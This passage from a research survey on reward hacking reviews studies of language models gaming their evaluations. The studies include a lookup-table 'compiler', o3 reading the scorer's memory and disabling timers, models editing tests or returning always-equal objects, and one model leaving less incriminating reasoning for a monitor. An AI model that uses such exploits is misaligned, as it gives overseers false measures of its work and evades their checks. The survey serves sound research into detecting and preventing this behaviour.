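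gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, passed more hidden tests and so had smaller gaps. Even the strongest models had a gap, and a good general score didn't guarantee a small one. For example, Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points under three different search strategies.

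Larger tasks had larger gaps, and the 90th percentile of the gap, which reflects the worst runs, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation, because some short programs have difficult interactions and some long ones divide easily into parts.

### Does the gap measure exploitation?

One agent clearly exploited the visible tests when its task was to write a C compiler, which translates C programs into machine instructions. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognized each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

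An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded it because the table scored higher. Selecting on the proxy therefore made the result worse, which this report calls closed proxy failure.

Such exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues say this agent was not deliberately hacking. Weaker models produced more such programs, which explains much of the trend.

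Ordinary mistakes can produce the same trend. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time, each visible test checks one feature, and each hidden test needs five features to work. If failures are independent, the program passes 95% of the visible tests but only 0.95^5, or about 77%, of the hidden ones, a gap of 18 points. A stronger model whose features work 99% of the time passes 99% of the visible tests and about 95% of the hidden ones, a gap of 4 points. Both models pass nearly all the visible tests, and the stronger one has a much smaller gap, although neither has exploited anything.

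Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one compiler outside SpecBench, under human supervision and using a different collection of tests. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Gaming the visible tests could not have caused this gap, because the compiler was never optimized on them. Most of its failures involved accepting invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The tests used in its development contained only valid programs, so that proxy may have contributed to the gap. Some agents, by contrast, produced compilers that didn't work at all, and these had a gap of zero because they failed both the visible and hidden tests.

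An experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps separate a lack of ability from a lack of incentive. They added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the hidden set unchanged. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work but had lacked feedback that required it. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Some of those programs were probably too difficult for the agents.

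The gap is best read as an upper estimate of how much the visible score overstates the program's quality. Some of it is proxy failure, and some is poor generalization that would have occurred under any visible tests. Stronger models have smaller gaps, which is good evidence that they write better programs but much weaker evidence that they are less inclined to exploit a test.

### Exploits by a model that could describe the user's intent

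A model's intentions are easier to judge when it interferes with the scoring itself. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, describes many such cases involving OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scoring code's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the timer, which made the program appear almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 redefined equality between results so that every comparison succeeded.

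METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the first of these tasks followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its exploits were acceptable. The "no" answers show that o3 could recognize the conflict when asked, which the traffic policy in Pan and colleagues' experiment could not do. They don't prove that o3 represented the conflict while it was working, because it gave them afterwards.

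The researchers also added instructions to one task, in which o3 had to speed up a program, and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned a hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
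| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, these differences could easily be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. A model that better understands the designer's intent can therefore still hack if it isn't disposed to act on that intent.

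How often o3 hacked depended heavily on the task. METR found hacks in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, but in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR points out that its tests do not reward the model, so they show habits that o3 probably acquired in training. The tests cannot show how those habits developed.

### Hacking rates in 2026

Newer models still hack, but measured rates of hacking don't rise steadily with capability. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

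Cheating on this scale makes capability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Sol's was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave about 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error. METR considered none of these figures reliable. A capability score that counts successful hacks as successes will rise with hacking, even if capability and hacking are otherwise unrelated.

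The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill, where models search simulated computer systems for hidden strings. Every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time, and more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

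OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with the less capable Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Less serious flags fell from 19.5% of tasks with Sol to 13.6% with Astra, and flags for reward hacking were among those that fell. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview had the lowest hacking rates of the models compared on impossible coding problems, at 37.5% and 20.0% in two versions of the test.

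These percentages are not comparable with one another, because they come from different tasks and count different things:

| Model | What the figure counts | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts to hack an early version of the MirrorCode tasks | about 80% | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Successful solutions to SWE-bench Pro that retrieved a known answer | 63% | Rogero |
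| GPT-5.6 Sol | Going beyond the authorized target on difficult or impossible tasks | 48% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 0% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacks on impossible coding problems | 37.5% and 20.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
| GPT-5.4 | Runs with cheating in AISI's tests | 14.1% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Serious flags on internal coding tasks | 0.135% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 0.063% | OpenAI |

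The comparison between Sol and Astra uses the same tasks for both models, so it is the clearest case here of a more capable model misbehaving less. The comparison has two weaknesses. The monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra also mentioned more often that it might be under evaluation, in 9.6% of runs compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI removed the runs where either model mentioned this and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra, but a model can adjust its behavior for a test without mentioning it.

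OpenAI also changed how it trained Astra, from the pretraining data to the grading of responses in reinforcement learning, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of capability alone. But it shows that a developer can raise capability while lowering the measured rate of misbehaviour.

Rogero's survey concludes that the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. A report by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found more hacking in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same trend, except among Anthropic's Claude models. Rogero is more confident that capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. A weak model cannot search another program's memory for an answer, so greater expressivity does give models more ways to hack here. But the evidence for growing sophistication consists mostly of individual cases,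 and evaluators are more likely to write up striking ones.

### What "capability" mixes together

A more capable model may be better at finding exploits, doing the task honestly and understanding what the designer wants. It has often also had more training on proxies. Some of these differences can increase hacking, while others can reduce it.

The earlier coding example shows how the first two compete. Honest solutions again make up 30% of outputs at the start, exploits always pass, and the optimization pressure β is 20. Only the starting share of exploits and the honest pass rate change:

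| Model | Honest solutions that pass | Exploits before training | Exploits after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 0.01% | 1.8% |
| Finds exploits 100 times as often | 80% | 1% | 65% |
| Better at honest work | 95% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Better at honest work, finds exploits 10 times as often | 95% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Better at honest work, finds exploits 100 times as often | 95% | 1% | 8.3% |

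Raising the honest pass rate from 80% to 95% cuts the ratio of exploits to honest solutions by a factor of e^(0.15 × 20), or about 20. Hacking still falls if the model also becomes 10 times as likely to try an exploit, but rises if it becomes 100 times as likely. The model is more capable in both cases, so knowing that a model is more capable isn't enough to predict whether it will hack more.

More training on the proxy corresponds to a higher β. In the last row of the table, doubling β to 40 raises the share of exploits from 8.3% to about 20%.

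Understanding the designer's intent affects this calculation only if it changes what the model tries or what earns reward. A model that tends to respect the user's wishes may use that understanding to avoid exploits, which lowers their starting share, while a model that tends to maximize its score can use it to predict what a grader will check. AISI's tests of Astra, described in OpenAI's system card, suggest that clear instructions can greatly change how some models behave. In simulated security challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The instructions given to o3 had no comparable effect, although the two tests involved very different tasks.

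*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides some of the most useful comparisons for separating these factors. It gives models multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs, in an environment with realistic shortcuts, and records separately whether the final answer is correct and whether the model used an exploit. Across the 13 models, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.26 between success rate and exploit rate, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had nearly the same success rate (88.5% and 87.9%), but Opus used no exploits and o3 used them in 11.8% of runs.

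Thaman also wrote harder versions of the tasks with the same exploits available. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often, with o3 rising from 11.8% to 19.6% and Opus 4.5 from zero to 1.2%. The increase for Opus is too small to be reliable on its own, but the agreement across all the models is strong evidence. Each model is compared with itself, so the increase can't be due to differences in skill at finding exploits or in past training. The result fits the earlier calculation, in which exploits gain most when honest attempts often fail. It also suggests that a model may hack less simply because a benchmark has become easy for it, and may start again on harder work.

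Two DeepSeek models come closest to isolating the effect of further training. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and their initial training on text. V3 was then trained mainly on example responses, and R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, while their success rates were much closer, at 77.8% and 81.2%. The two training procedures differ in other ways, so Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association, not as a clean experiment.

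The studies hold different things fixed:

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Network size | Task and proxy | True reward falls for 5 of 9 proxies |
| Thaman, harder tasks | Difficulty of honest work | Model and available exploits | More exploits in all 13 models |
| Thaman, DeepSeek pair | Training after the initial stage | Architecture, initial training and tasks | 0.6% and 13.9% |
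| METR, instructions to o3 | Statement of intent | Model and task | No clear effect |
| Zhao and colleagues, across models | The whole model | Tasks and tests | Smaller gaps in stronger models |
| OpenAI, Sol and Astra | The whole model | Tasks | Fewer flags for the stronger model |

None of them isolates the ability to find exploits, which is the part of capability the simple prediction is about. Even Pan and colleagues' larger networks also got better at honest work, as the Riverraid example shows. A clean test would compare language models that succeed equally often by honest means and had the same training on the proxy, but differ in how many exploits they can carry out.

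## Do richer environments produce more hacking?

Every tool, file or action an engineer adds to an environment may provide another way to raise the proxy without serving the goal. John and colleagues' second condition therefore suggests that richer environments produce more hacking. Pan and colleagues' traffic policies fit this prediction, since they earned less true reward when they could control acceleration more finely.

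But adding to an environment can also make honest work easier, or make an existing exploit harder to find. A fair test has to change the environment while keeping the model the same.

### Flawed rewards and loose environments

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. It distinguishes flawed rewards from under-constrained environments. With a flawed reward, a system keeps to the intended rules but earns reward for the wrong thing. In an under-constrained environment, the reward may describe the desired outcome well, but the system can reach that outcome in a way the designers never meant to allow.

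Both problems occurred in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units' health or shields. One enemy race has shields that regenerate, so the agents learned to damage them, let them recover and damage them again instead of destroying the units.

In experiments without this damage reward, the agents' reward rose and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the learning software controlled them. The game's built-in AI, which fought fairly well, then took over the units.

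The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues note that if the researchers had instead penalized the agents for leaving, the same behaviour would have counted as exploiting a flawed reward. Their distinction therefore depends partly on how the researchers fix the problem. In the causal diagram, both exploits are c3 paths, and each needed an environment that permitted it and a proxy that rewarded it.

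In another case, the physical world added a way to hack the score. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. They deliberately left out capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the frequency. A circuit scored well if its signal was close to 25,000 cycles per second and stayed steady over a two-millisecond sample. The algorithm found a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simplified simulation would not have contained those signals.

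In a third case, researchers trained a controller to hold plasma in place inside a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, by adjusting the reactor's magnetic coils. The controller succeeded, but it used coils meant for another purpose, which put the machine under mechanical strain. The researchers removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it, and the new controller managed the plasma without the strain.

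These 26 accounts show that an environment can supply an exploit, but not how often that happens. Dharna and colleagues chose them because they were surprising, and nobody counted the rich environments in which training went as planned. The accounts are therefore consistent with a failure rate of one project in ten or one in ten thousand.

### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating rates with coding tasks that no model can pass honestly. Its tasks come from two coding benchmarks, with the unit tests changed to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong value, such as 3 where the specification implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input. The model is instructed to follow the specification and leave the tests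 alone, so any pass counts as cheating.

SWE-bench gives the model a much richer environment than LiveCodeBench. The 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench are short algorithm problems, and in the main experiment the model had no tools and could only submit code. The 349 tasks from SWE-bench involve real software projects with many files, and the model could run commands and edit any file, including the tests. On the one-off versions, GPT-5 cheated in 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks and 76% of the SWE-bench tasks. The second condition predicts a difference in this direction, but the benchmarks also differ in the kind of work and the number of turns, so the tools may explain only part of the gap.

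On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The models used four methods: editing the tests, writing objects that counted as equal to anything, tracking earlier calls so that the same input could return a different result the second time, and recognizing a test's input and returning the expected value. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods regularly.

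When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and worked well against Opus 4.1, which relied on editing them. It did less to stop models that used the other three methods, because it left those methods open.

The researchers also changed the instructions and gave models a way to stop. All the figures below are for conflicting tests.

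| Change | Benchmark | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
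| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code around that test. They almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the short problems, even though the same exploits remained available. The number of available exploits is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will use one.

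The option to stop is even stronger evidence against the simple prediction that richer environments produce more hacking. It gave the models an additional action, yet GPT-5 and o3 cheated much less often, although Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. An added action can be an honest way out as well as an exploit. Since ordinary tasks usually have an honest solution, these rates probably also overstate how often the same models would cheat in normal work.

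### Adding tools and removing permissions

Zhong and colleagues also tested the same models with a simple and a fuller set of tools. On SWE-bench, the fuller set increased both honest success and cheating. The simple set already let the model run any shell command, so the extra tools probably made existing exploits easier without opening many new ones. On LiveCodeBench, most models cheated more with the fuller set, though o3 did not. Models with the fuller set also got 25 turns on these tasks instead of 10. The researchers suspect that the models' earlier training mostly used tools, which may have made them more inclined to cheat when they have tools.

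Thaman took the opposite approach and closed off parts of an environment. In one task, an agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. In one run, o3 listed the folder's contents, found a grader file that already contained the identifiers, and copied them, finishing in two calls. When Thaman removed the grader's files, o3 solved the task honestly.

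Thaman tested four such restrictions, separately and together, and averaged the results over all models and tasks:

| Environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% |
| Random file names or markers for each task | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Fewer readable files | 4.1% |
| Protected grader and strict output format | 3.8% |
| All four restrictions | 0.8% |

The success rate fell only from 83.2% in the original environment to 82.8% with all four restrictions, so the access that Thaman removed apparently contributed little to honest work. Applied separately, the four restrictions reduced hacking by a total of 8.5 percentage points, more than the original hacking rate of 6.5%, so some of them probably blocked the same exploits. Only limiting the readable files tests richness directly, because step checks and a stricter format also change what earns credit.

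*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested agents that edited code to improve a machine learning model's test score. The study independently varied whether an agent could change the program that computed the score and whether it could read the test data during training. Scripted attacks always succeeded when the access they needed was allowed, and never otherwise.

Unscripted agents changed the scoring program in half of their runs, but this affected the score only when the program was unprotected. The protected version computed the score from an untouched copy, so tampering could not succeed there. The permission to read the test data is more informative, because no unscripted agent read the data even when allowed to. The two permissions would count equally in a measure of richness, but they had completely different effects.

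This is weak evidence about current systems. Atinafu and Cohen used TinyLlama and a Qwen model, both modest by 2026 standards. They also ran two agent designs equally often, so a rate of exactly 50% may mean that one design always changed the scoring program and the other never did.

Longer tasks give a model more states and more opportunities to act. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. Thaman tested chains of up to seven steps, with later steps using files from earlier ones. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. The exploit rate rose sharply at five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly in longer chains.

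Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. The agent can check its own work on the earlier steps. If this is right, the chain's length matters less than whether it includes a step whose success the agent cannot confirm. The jump also rests on little data. Thaman ran five chains of each length per model, or 65 per length across all models, so the average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five corresponds to about five chains. Zhao and colleagues also found that the gap between visible and hidden test results grew with program size, but ordinary mistakes account for part of that gap.

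### How a rich environment can hide an exploit

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added a simulated file system to text games and planted exploits in it. In Wordle, where a player has to guess a secret five-letter word, one exploit was a file containing the word. Another was a bug, visible in the game's source code, that filled out a short guess with letters from the secret word. Because the researchers had planted the exploits, they could automatically detect when either was used.

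The researchers then made the file with the answer harder to find. At the easiest level, the prompt told the model where the file was. At later levels, they put it among decoys, moved it into deeper folders, added more folders and files, and finally encrypted it. Hacking fell as the file became harder to find. Two of the five models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, always opened the file at the easiest level and never at any other.

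Permission may explain part of the initial drop, since a model could reasonably take the file's location in its prompt as an invitation to read it. It doesn't explain the decline at later levels. Those environments were richer by a simple count of files and folders, but the exploit was harder to reach.

More time can help models find an exploit. When three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often needed several games to find the exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues treat this repetition as evidence of deliberate exploitation, though they concede that an agent may open a file out of curiosity.

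A better training method can also find an exploit that was already in the environment but that earlier methods missed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained on NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 with many obscure rules. The agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed, but this agent, which also received rewards based on a language model's sense of progress, appeared to succeed 40% of the time. In fact, it was staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make nearby monsters look like random other characters. Whenever a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the reward program recorded a success.

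A richer environment can also affect hacking by making honest work harder. In most of the models and games that Roth and colleagues compared, hacking increased with difficulty, such as when they allowed fewer guesses in Wordle or added disks to the Tower of Hanoi. Hacking also increased on Thaman's harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite on SWE-bench, where models cheated more on impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy.

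The results may differ because only some kinds of difficulty make cheating harder. Adding disks to the puzzle makes an honest solution longer but leaves the file with the answer just as easy to open. In a complicated software project, a model may have to understand much of the code before it can cheat, so the exploit gets harder too. If this explanation is right, a richer environment increases hacking when it adds more difficulty to honest work than to the exploit.

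### Hacking in a plain text task

A reward can fail even when the model has no tools or files. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions, using only superficial features of the text as the reward:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

Each feature is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped at three in either direction. The formula has no term for whether the answer is correct, or even present.

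On 320 test questions, the share of responses with an answer in the required form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Overall accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because a missing answer counted as wrong. The average response grew from 107 words to 193, and the responses contained more citations and jargon.

Sahoo and Shenk argue that avoiding an answer is the optimal response to this reward. Their proposition assumes that the model can produce the same surface features with or without an answer. It then has two parts:

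- A policy that never answers earns at least as much proxy reward as any policy with the same average surface features.
- It earns strictly more than a policy that sometimes gives a committed answer with fewer of those features, such as a bare "Answer: Yes".

The reward contains no term for the answer, so two policies with identical features receive the same reward. Replacing a long response with a short answer reduces the features and therefore the reward.

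The first part of the proposition shows that the reward gives the model no reason to answer the question, but it doesn't show that the reward favours leaving the answer out of a response of the same length. A model could write the same long essay and then answer the question, and its reward would be no lower. If there is room, the two extra words would even earn about 0.01 more for length.

In the second half of training, many responses probably ran out of space before reaching the answer. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the instructions put the answer at the end. The reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit, and responses in that half averaged 250 tokens. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that the limit may explain some or all of the missing answers, and that a test with a higher limit could settle the question.

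The evidence that the model could still reason is also weak. When it answered, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before training, but this figure comes from only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among answered questions fell, with one correct answer out of five. The experiment used one model and one random seed.

Even so, it shows that reward hacking doesn't need a rich set of tools. The model only needed to be able to write longer, more legal-sounding text, which the proxy rewarded whether or not it answered the question. Plain text is also less restrictive than it looks, because even a short response can take an enormous number of forms.

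Executable code may still offer more opportunities for hacking. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, a system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, told Dharna and colleagues that code is probably more prone to reward hacking than more restricted outputs. Code can interfere with the program that runs it. FunSearch once found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier.

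### Richness and variety

Richness is the range of things a model can do or encounter within a task, and increasing it can give the model new ways to get reward. It is different from variety, which is how much the tasks differ from one another. More variety can stop an existing way of getting reward from working.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports a related failure in CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward by reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end. Adding variety to the training, by putting the coin in other places in some levels, reduced this behaviour.

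The reward in CoinRun was correct, so this was not proxy failure in the sense used here. The agents had learned a spurious correlation between the end of the level and the coin. As long as that correlation held, running to the right earned the same reward as looking for the coin, so training did not favor either behavior.

The exponential tilt shows why varied levels help. Suppose the coin is elsewhere in a fraction v of the levels, and an agent that runs right always misses it there. Looking for the coin then earns v more reward on average, so training at pressure β multiplies its share relative to running right by e^(vβ). At β = 20, this factor is 1 when no levels are varied, about 2.7 when 5% are, and about 55 when 20% are.

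The same reasoning applies to an exploit, but variety has to make it fail often enough that it earns less than honest work. In the earlier coding example, an honest solution earned an average reward of 0.8 and the exploit earned 1. If varied tests made the exploit fail on 10% of tasks, it would still earn 0.9, and training would continue to favour it. If it failed on 30%, it would earn 0.7, and training would favour the honest solution. On harder tasks, where honest solutions earn less, the exploit would have to fail more often.

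Variety therefore works best against exploits that depend on a detail staying the same, such as hard-coding the answers to a fixed set of tests, and does little against an exploit that works on every task. Khalifa and colleagues trained their models on many different number puzzles, but changing the numbers did not stop a model that rewrote the check to accept any answer.

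## Which training setups produce hacking, and what happens when one condition is weakened?

Engineers can score a model's outputs with a learned reward model or an automatic verifier. They can use the scores to adjust the model's parameters (its weights), pick one response out of many, or decide which instructions the model receives. If John and colleagues are right, all of these setups should produce hacking whenever the score has consequences and a way to score well without meeting the goal can be reached. Remedies provide another test of this claim, because each should work only to the extent that it weakens one of these two conditions.

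### What the proxy checks and how finely it scores

An automatic verifier can be as easy to hack as a reward model if it checks the wrong thing. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several rewards for models that answer questions about images. On chart questions, one reward checked only the response's format. Training against it multiplied the reward by 4.7 but accuracy by only 1.1. Accuracy rose by 0.172 per unit of reward, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that took the answer into account. Accuracy didn't fall, so this was mostly wasted optimization, but the gap shows how much the result depends on which ways of earning reward are available to the model.

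The number of distinct scores a proxy can give also matters, and its effect differs between selection and training. In the earlier coding example, 30% of a model's programs are honest and pass 80% of the time, while 1% are exploits that always pass. Out of every 100 programs, 24 honest ones and one exploit pass. If the verifier gives only 1 or 0, best-of-n sampling cannot rank one passing program above another, so it returns an exploit at most 4% of the time, however many candidates it draws.

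Training compounds the exploit's small advantage. If an engineer trains the model to imitate the selected programs, samples new ones from it and repeats the process, each round multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest programs by 1/0.8, or 1.25. Exploits make up 4% of the selected programs after one round, 24% after ten and 74% after twenty.

A learned reward model gives finer scores than a pass/fail verifier, so as n grows, best-of-n can keep moving towards whatever the model overrates, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The verifier's coarse scores create c3 paths, but they also limit how strongly a single round of selection can favour those paths.

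### Feedback that leaves the weights unchanged

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of using a score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising a prompt the model will reuse. The comparison is theoretical and includes no new experiments on language models. Its main example is an exact calculation with five possible outputs.

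| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Wahi represents training by the exponential tilt and selection by best-of-n with up to 4,096 candidates. A prompt can shift probability only along one fixed direction and only by a limited amount. Without optimization, the average true reward is about 0.31. Wahi's values give these results:

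| Method | Highest true reward under A | Final true reward under A | Final true reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under proxy A, selection does best with eight candidates. With a thousand, it almost always finds output e, and the true reward falls to about 0.10. The prompt's limits protect it from this failure because they keep it from concentrating on e. Under proxy B, those limits hardly help because the overrated output is already common. Selection also fails with fewer candidates under proxy B, choosing this worthless output 94% of the time with only four.

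The final figures show that proxy failure can occur without changing the weights, and that the same restriction can be protective or nearly useless depending on where the proxy's errors lie. They don't rank the methods by danger, because each figure depends on where Wahi stopped the optimization.

Wahi proves that if one set of policies contains another, the proxy's largest possible overestimate of the goal is at least as great in the larger set. It doesn't follow that an optimizer will find a policy with that overestimate, or that training can produce every policy a prompt can.

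Policies that stay closer to the starting policy aren't necessarily less vulnerable to hacking either. In a three-output example, Wahi compares two small sets of policies whose maximum KL divergences from the starting policy are about 0.28 and 0.013. The closer set allows the larger overestimate, 0.40 compared with 0.33, because its policies move towards the overrated output, while those in the other set move away from it.

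Distance can still limit the damage when the proxy's errors are bounded. If the errors lie within a range of width M, a KL divergence of d can change the average gap between proxy and goal by at most

M × √(d/2)

If the verifier and the goal are both always 0 or 1, M is at most 2, so a divergence of 0.02 can widen the gap by at most 0.2. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a tiny divergence could accompany an enormous false reward only because the errors had no such bound. Limiting a prompt's length gives no comparable guarantee, since one added line can change a model's behaviour more than several added pages.

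Wahi also reports a case from a working system in which a language model judged the reasons given for each decision. After one revision to the prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of responses whose reasons the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but precision in identifying defects did not change. In this single case, which had no controlled comparison, the prompt selected by score improved the proxy but not this measure of the goal.

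In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran a more systematic comparison in three deliberately flawed environments. The first used multiple-choice questions, half of them with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint, so a policy with a perfect reward would get half the questions wrong. The second rewarded agreeing with users' false ideas if their history showed they trusted AI advice. The third rewarded a model for expressing confidence in its own word puzzles, because mentioning flaws could lower its grade.

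The researchers compared reinforcement learning with GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises another model's instructions to raise its reward. GEPA found prompts that produced frequent hacking, and most of these prompts described the hack in plain English. One instructed the model to check whether a user was trusting or sceptical and confirm or debunk the user's suspicion accordingly. Hacks appeared less consistently in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning, even when those models hacked at similar rates.

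Deleting the descriptions of hacking from the prompt reduced hacking and improved true performance, although leftover phrases sometimes induced hacking. This is good evidence that the feedback had put much of the exploit into the prompt. The method can miss a hack that the model already performs without instructions, because such a hack need not appear in the prompt.

In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Prompt optimization makes a few large changes instead of many small ones, and some strategies may be hard to put into words. The gap narrowed when the researchers showed GEPA, the prompt optimizer, examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Some strategies were therefore representable as prompts, but GEPA did not reach them without the examples.

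According to Wahi, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning was better at discovering loopholes. In one social media engagement example, the gap was 25-fold. Wahi cautions against using this figure to measure how much more reinforcement learning hacks in general, since reward scales differ between environments. Feedback through selection or prompts can cause the same kind of failure as training, but the methods differ in which exploits they find and how long those exploits last.

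### Cheating that spreads without a reward

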